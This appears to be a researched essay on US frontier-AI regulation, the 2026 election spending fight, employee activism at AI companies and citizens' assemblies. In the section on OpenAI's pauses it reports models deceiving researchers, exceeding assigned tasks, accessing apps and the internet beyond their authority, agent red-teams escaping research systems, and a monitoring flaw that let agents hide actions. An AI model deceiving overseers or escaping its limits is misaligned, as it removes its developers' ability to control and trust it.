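A state law on AI models is harder for a developer to avoid than a local vote against a data center. The developer can often build the data center in another town, but a state law can cover any company that offers its models in the state, wherever it trains them. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since September 2025, though all three are weaker than a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Federal officials have tried to override state AI laws, and people on both sides of that dispute spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections.

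### California's first bill

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that the California Legislature passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety plan.

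Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a disaster of similar size, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

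If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. An override required two thirds of each house. The Assembly vote had been six short of that, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto since around 1980. The veto was pivotal, since the bill would have become law without it.

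Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size instead of by how risky their use was, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. It would have covered a large model doing harmless work but not a small one making dangerous decisions. This criticism of computing thresholds is fair, but it can't fully explain the veto, since a year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He may have found a crude threshold easier to accept in a law that required much less of the companies it covered.

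### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, experts convened by Newsom recommended principles for regulating frontier models, and Wiener drew on them for a new bill, SB 53. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. A California Assembly analysis listed civil society groups, labor and Anthropic among the bill's supporters, and several technology trade groups among its opponents. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after the veto.

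SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model above the threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers without losing their jobs. Only the attorney general can enforce the framework and reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

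The law firm Steptoe noted that SB 53 dropped the "kill switch" and outside audits of earlier proposals. It also dropped the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 1047 would have held every developer to a standard of reasonable care set by the state, whereas SB 53 has each company write its own standard. The state can punish a company only for breaking that standard, misleading the public or failing to file required documents. A company that openly described weak precautions and followed them would probably comply with the law.

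### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a form closer to SB 1047 that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk noted that she signed about a week after President Trump ordered federal action against state AI laws. The order may have influenced her, but she could also have wanted to match California's rules for other reasons, such as sparing companies two sets of paperwork.

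Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. It uses California's revenue test instead of one based on training costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also drops the original bill's requirement for outside audits. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

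New York's law still goes further than California's in a few respects. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file an ownership statement before operating in the state, and they pay for a new office that oversees them. The state's financial regulator can write further rules without returning to the legislature. But the act does not protect whistleblowers.

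Illinois restored one of the lost provisions. SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit. If Congress passes its own rules, a company can follow the federal rules instead only if they are at least as strict and include independent audits.

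| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| **Main duties fall on developers with** | A model above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | A model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
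| **Bars release at unreasonable risk** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Requires ability to shut down** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Yearly outside audit** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Time to report an incident** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Dougherty (2026) reported in Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Their laws probably reach further than that. A developer is unlikely to give up California or train a separate model for it, so a safety practice it adopts for one state will usually apply everywhere. A fourth state's law would therefore add little unless it required something new, as Illinois did with audits.

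### Whether the laws have changed what developers do

So far no public evidence clearly shows that any of these laws has changed a developer's conduct. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. California's has been in force for nearly a year, but much of what it requires was already normal. According to its preamble, the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as an industry practice, so the law has almost no effect on whether those companies publish one.

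The preamble adds that some companies disclosed too little, so any change should be easiest to see at those companies. The law may also have made other companies keep promises they would otherwise have dropped, since breaking a published framework is now illegal. But it also gives them a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break. A company can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

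The one-million-dollar penalty is small for these companies. It is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Bad publicity or an investor lawsuit might worry them more.

On a plain reading of California's SB 53, OpenAI may not have had to report the breach of Hugging Face. The law defines a critical safety incident as one involving death or injury, more than $1 billion of damage, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the breach, and it began inside a test. OpenAI made it public anyway, but a company could keep a similar breach quiet. New York and Illinois use the same definition. SB 1047 had a broader one, which included a model acting on its own in ways that no user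 had requested, if this clearly raised the risk of a critical harm.

California will publish its first summary of reported incidents in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. The summaries will combine incidents and omit company names, and assessments of internal risks will stay confidential. The summaries should show whether companies are reporting any incidents, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether a particular developer has become more careful.

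### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin overstates senators' opposition, because Ted Cruz, the provision's main supporter, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and he was clearly going to lose. Still, the provision failed while Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and the White House. An attempt to put similar language into that year's defense bill also failed.

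Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

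Neither the framework nor the proposed statement is binding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make the law expensive to keep. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. EPIC said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it.

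Congress could settle the question by passing a law. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House proposal in June 2026 included a three-year preemption of state AI laws. The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". In exchange, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which cover most of what California, New York and Illinois have just required.

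On November 19, after the election, Trahan proposed a different rule called floor preemption, under which federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal one would replace California's 15-day deadline. Comparisons will often be harder, because a state's law may be stricter than federal law on audits and looser on reporting, and somebody would have to decide whether it was more protective overall. Lau and colleagues noted that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

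### Rival networks and the 2026 campaign

The dispute over preemption extended to the election. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, founded a few months later to oppose Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards.

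Public First's money also comes largely from the AI world. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. The contest was therefore partly a dispute among people who make or finance AI.

NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First put its own spending at more than $63 million. The writer Molly White, who runs a spending tracker, found only $79 million in House and Senate races. The larger totals probably include other costs, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Either way, the groups spent far less than the $445 million that Musk spent on the election.

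Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, was the main target. In June he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, so Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the author of a major AI law.

The defeat affected AI policy less than one might expect from the amount spent on the race. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat went to someone with broadly similar views, though less experience writing such laws. Outside AI money supporting Bores was nearly twice the amount opposing him, so spending alone is unlikely to have decided the race. The attack on him also backfired, as it mobilized supporters of AI safety, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation after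 employees protested.

Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race was at least $4.1 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

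In November, voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, with two races still undecided at the time of NDTV Profit's count. They elected 10 of the 17 Public First backed, including Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 law. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

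### Whether voters chose AI regulation

The win rates are poor evidence of what either network achieved, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. For example, if 36 of its 48 candidates each had a 97 percent chance of winning without its help and the other 12 each had an even chance, it could expect about 41 wins without spending anything. A network that backed candidates in closer races could have a lower win rate but more influence on the results.

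Carson's claim has a similar weakness. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, took a Senate majority of 56 to 44, and gained six governorships. A party that gains this much nationally wins many races regardless of its candidates' views on AI. Rutinel's district had elected a Republican by less than one percentage point in 2024, so even a slight national swing could have flipped it. Wiener ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win. Public First's support may have helped him beat other Democrats, but it did not take a seat from the Republicans. It is hard to credit the nuclear freeze campaign with the Democrats' gains in 1982 for the same reason.

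AI also probably did not decide who would control Congress. Democrats could have lost 41 of their 259 House seats and five of their Senate seats and still had majorities in both chambers. To decide control of either chamber, AI would have had to account for that entire margin, with no contribution from the economy, Trump's popularity or the usual midterm losses of a president's party.

Polls are better evidence of a mandate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in how they voted for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that two thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it, though MeteoWeb gave the figure as 57 percent. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI.

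The 56 percent figure is hard to interpret because the question combined AI with data centers, so someone worried only about an electricity bill could have said yes. It also asked how much the subject mattered but not what voters wanted done about it, and people can call many issues a major factor. In the years before 2026, when pollsters asked Americans to name the country's biggest problem in their own words, very few said AI. The AI hacking incidents and the fights over data centers may have changed that. A new open-ended poll would be a better measure than the exit poll.

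The campaigns gave voters little help in choosing between AI policies. The two networks' television and digital ads largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Voters who backed a candidate after seeing such an ad were not choosing a policy on frontier models. Other groups ran ads about AI, and some candidates made it central to their campaigns. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence. William Lawrence won a House seat after campaigning against local data centers and calling for a pause in AI development. Their victories show that a candidate can take these positions and win, but both benefited from the same national swing.

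Most voters probably wanted more control over AI, but few seem to have chosen their representative mainly for that reason. Politicians may respond anyway. In *Mandate Politics* (2006), the political scientists Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson found that members of Congress changed how they voted after elections widely seen as mandates, then drifted back toward their usual positions. The members acted on what they believed about the election, whether or not it was correct. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, told NDTV Profit that members will now fear voters more than pro-AI spending.

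Some of the people Leading the Future helped already sound that way. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, whom it backed for governor of Florida, came out for state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. If the election does influence AI law, it will probably do so through politicians like these, and the study of earlier mandates suggests that the opportunity may be brief.

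### What the new Congress can change

The new majority takes office in January with full control over what each house debates. It can call executives to testify and demand documents without the president's signature. Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so all 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. A Leading the Future spokesman pointed this out to NDTV Profit after the election. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto any bill they passed.

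Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. If every member votes, 259 House Democrats need 31 more votes and 56 Senate Democrats need 11. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto favors light regulation. AI rules would have a better chance if Congress attached them to a bill that Trump wants. The annual defense bill is the usual choice, and Congress overrode his veto of one in January 2021.

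Democrats may be able to use preemption as a bargaining chip. Companies that face several sets of state rules have a reason to want one national standard, just as American producers of CFCs preferred a treaty to a law that bound only them. Republicans might accept federal audits in return for an end to stricter state laws. Trahan's redraft would protect those state laws but remove much of what Republicans and the industry stood to gain from a deal. If the bill loses the four Republican votes as a result, the states will keep their laws and there will be no federal one. Whether that is better than the original bill depends on how much federal audits and emergency powers would improve on what Illinois and the other states already require.

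The election has made it easier to block bills in Congress. A bill that only weakened state AI laws would now have to pass a Democratic House. The effect is limited, since Republicans could not pass a bill overriding state laws even when they held both houses, and the Justice Department can keep suing states without Congress.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the most ambitious proposal and the least likely to pass. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency was in place. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Some models already write code for their developers and have attacked real systems, so the bill's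 reach would depend on how many of the criteria a model had to meet. The bill would change far more than a disclosure law, but it would need the support of the same four Republican senators and the president.

For now, the nearest thing to a national rule is the voluntary accord on safety audits that Trump signed in September. The other signers were Amodei, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord fits what AP described as Trump's preference for "self-policing". If the companies meet this month's deadline for hiring external auditors, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. A summer of hacking incidents and the executives' own calls for caution encouraged the accord, and public alarm may have as well. Unlike the Illinois law, the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor or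 withdraws.

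## What employees and executives of AI companies have changed

Employees can slow an AI company without legislation by refusing to do the work. Perhaps a few thousand people know how to train a frontier model. Companies struggle to replace them and rivals are eager to hire them, so they can threaten to leave without risking much. They also know about dangers that outsiders cannot see. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that, until governments oversaw AI companies effectively, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", according to The Hill. Executives control a company more directly, but they depend on these employees and on investors.

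### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. In April 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned. That June, Google told staff it would let the contract lapse in March 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

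The employees got most of what they wanted from Google, but the Pentagon hired other companies. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work and in 2024 won a $480 million contract for a system built on Maven. The petition therefore changed who did the work and may have delayed it a little. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. By then Google also seemed less afraid of its staff, having fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government.

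Employees at rival companies have since tried to prevent this kind of leakage by acting together. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on military AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating to take up an arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand". In the race game, this amounts to trying to raise each side's confidence that the other would hold back.

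### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

At OpenAI, employees overruled the board by threatening to leave. Unusually, the company had a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity and none to investors. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's employees, and within days more than 700 of about 770 had threatened to move there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

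The directors could replace a chief executive but not nine tenths of the staff. If those people had gone to Microsoft, they could have built much the same models there without a nonprofit board above them. Many employees were loyal to Altman or angry that the board had explained so little. They also stood to lose money because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

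Accounts differ on whether the dismissal was about safety. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety had not prompted it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Either way, the employees weakened a safety check, because a board that cannot dismiss an executive it distrusts would also struggle to stop that executive from releasing a dangerous model. The nonprofit still has the formal power to appoint and remove directors, but any future board considering a similar dismissal will know that this one was reversed.

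### The letter on pacing AI

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several AI developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for people to control. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and policy tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

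akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from launch day, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Andrew Trask compared a slightly later count with LinkedIn headcounts and estimated that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces his figures. The signers were unusually senior and included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

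Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was therefore closer to a joint appeal to Washington from the companies and their staff, and it is poor evidence that employees can sway an unwilling employer.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, thought the letter was too mild. He said experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90 percent, and that a similar disagreement about a bridge would get it closed immediately. thezvi replied that the careful wording allowed so many people to sign. But the same wording means the government could grant the request without slowing AI development. Two months before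 the letter, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI safety, but nothing they have announced since would let them control the pace of development.

### Greg Brockman's second donation

OpenAI employees put more direct pressure on their own leaders over political money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposed Alex Bores. At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, to clarify its ties to the network, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon previewed a blog post on the subject for staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). In the post, OpenAI said no outside political group spoke for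 it.

The statement reassured some employees, but Transformer reported that the statement left out Lehane's part in setting up the network. The protest grew after Bores lost his primary later that month. Brockman eventually told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and that the super PAC was "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

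The withdrawal probably had little effect on the network's campaign. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and was still spending on at least 48 congressional races in late October. NDTV Profit reported that the network had announced $140 million in commitments and spent at least $54 million. Even if the $140 million included Brockman's second donation, losing it would have left $115 million, more than twice the reported spending. The protest may have done more to make the network embarrassing to support. In mid-October Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again.

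### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI development should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic could do only the first alone, and committed to it. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

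Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company began to carry out its promise in October by giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, although the company can redact customer data and certain technical details. The arrangement gives the public better information, but Anthropic still decides what to train and release.

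In November METR published a separate review, begun earlier in the year, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said the company had redacted the details of what was driving the speedup because they were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The finding shows that a company can speed up while its leaders worry about speed, as the race game predicts. It doesn't show whether Amodei's essay has since slowed Anthropic, because the essay came out while METR was still working on the review.

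### Pauses in training and release

Developers stopped some work in 2026, mostly because of security incidents or government action. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then stopped four pieces of work for its own reasons. Three involved reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

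| What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| RL training of its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | Resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned RL run | The same | Started again on August 28 |
| RL training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access in September | Resumed on October 1, after 11 days |
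| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authority | Released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17 |

When OpenAI announced the August pause, it said it was "pacing model development", and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the phrase echoed the employees' letter. The letter may have influenced OpenAI's wording, but it probably did not cause the pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began to suspend risky work immediately after the breach, which was before the letter appeared. The breach both alarmed the letter's signers and gave OpenAI its own reason to stop.

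Individual employees may still have influenced these decisions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter and also helps run the research that OpenAI paused. Someone in that position can slow training without a petition, but the public record does not show who argued for what.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra also followed internal tests. The model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). OpenAI released a replacement 17 to 47 days after the original's planned release, depending on the planned date in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as still competing intensely for business customers.

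The two training pauses add up to 25 days. A developer that worked twice as fast as the year before, but stopped completely for 25 days, would still do in 12 months what would have taken more than 22 months at the earlier pace. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development* that the point was "not to stop progress" but to keep its ability to control models ahead of what they could do.

The pauses were useful mainly because OpenAI made repairs during them. In September it set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. Its new monitoring continues, and uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors. Outsiders have not confirmed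 that the repairs are adequate. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Resigning or staying

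*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, says that people in an organization that is going wrong can leave (exit) or complain (voice). The possibility of exit makes complaints more powerful, because managers listen to people they are afraid of losing. But if those who care most leave first, fewer people remain to complain. About 350 OpenAI employees signed the pacing letter on its first day. If half of them resigned and the company replaced them with people who did not share their worries, the next petition would start with about 175 supporters.

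Resignation seems to work best when it reveals something. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though this put at risk shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After journalists revealed these terms, OpenAI released most former employees from such agreements and promised not to take back shares they had already earned. That helped other people speak, but did not directly change how OpenAI trained its models.

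A skilled person who resigns may also strengthen a rival. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, left in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike continued similar research at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded a few years earlier. Their departure created a company that now allows outside evaluators, but it also added a competitor to the race to build advanced AI.

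One argument for staying is that if a company can fill a post within a few months, a resignation barely slows it, and the replacement may be less cautious. Most of the Maven signers stayed at Google and still got the contract dropped. The OpenAI employees who objected to Brockman's donations also seem to have succeeded mostly from inside the company. But a safety-minded engineer who stays and helps build better models speeds up the race while waiting for a chance to influence it. These few famous cases don't show which choice usually does more good, because most resignations, and most complaints that managers ignore, never become public.

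In 2024, 13 people wrote an open letter asking AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism over risks and to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. California's SB 53 now gives some employees that protection by law. This makes speaking out safer, but a warning still has an effect only if regulators or the public act on it.

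A threat by many employees to leave together is much harder to ignore than a single resignation, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. But the threat works only while the company needs those employees. Anthropic disclosed in June that its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios. If AI systems take over the research as well, a mass resignation might no longer stop a project.

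### Employees and the electorate

One objection to the influence of AI company employees is that they are not accountable to voters. The Maven signers opposed work that an elected government wanted, and the OpenAI staff who restored Altman had a financial interest in the company's success. By Trask's count, only about 4 percent of employees at the three companies supported the pacing letter. But people are normally free to refuse work they think is wrong, and when Google's employees refused, the Pentagon could turn to other companies. The objection is stronger when employees at every capable company refuse together, because the government then has no alternative. Refusals that are easy to get around do little to change the outcome, so employees who gain more influence also need a better answer to this objection.

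The signers of the pacing letter asked governments to develop tools for pacing AI. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that democratic decisions about AI were impossible unless the public and policymakers had the information to make them. In September, three legislators who had led the writing of state AI safety laws called on developers to coordinate on the pace of AI, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But three legislators cannot speak for everyone AI affects, and they cannot exempt companies from federal antitrust law. Geoff Penington, another OpenAI signer, listed antitrust among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law. The companies would therefore probably need the federal government's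 permission to make such an agreement safely.

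## Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. If the lottery works, the members resemble the population far more closely than AI company employees do. Several governments and AI companies have tried this or a similar method on AI, but only for advice. Taiwan's assembly of March 2024 is the best-known case because a law followed within four months.

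### How an assembly works

Ireland's assembly on abortion, which began in 2016, followed the usual procedure. Organizers recruited 99 people to match the country by age, sex, region and social class. They needed these quotas because people who accept such invitations tend to be older and better educated than those who refuse. Over five weekends, members heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, discussed the evidence at small tables with facilitators, and voted by secret ballot. Nearly two thirds favored allowing abortion for any reason. The government had agreed in advance to answer each recommendation. It called a referendum, and in May 2018, 66 percent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

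Organizers can most easily skip the official reply. Without it, a government can praise the members and then do nothing.

### Taiwan's assembly of 2024

By early 2024, scammers were using deepfakes, fake videos made with AI, to advertise fraudulent investments to people in Taiwan. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, according to its report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. From the respondents, it chose a group that matched the population in gender, age and region. On March 23, 447 of them met online for one afternoon in 44 groups of about ten. They watched two short videos, discussed the options, and sent questions to a panel of eight experts.

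The software that ran the meetings displayed transcripts, summarized the discussion, prompted quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds.

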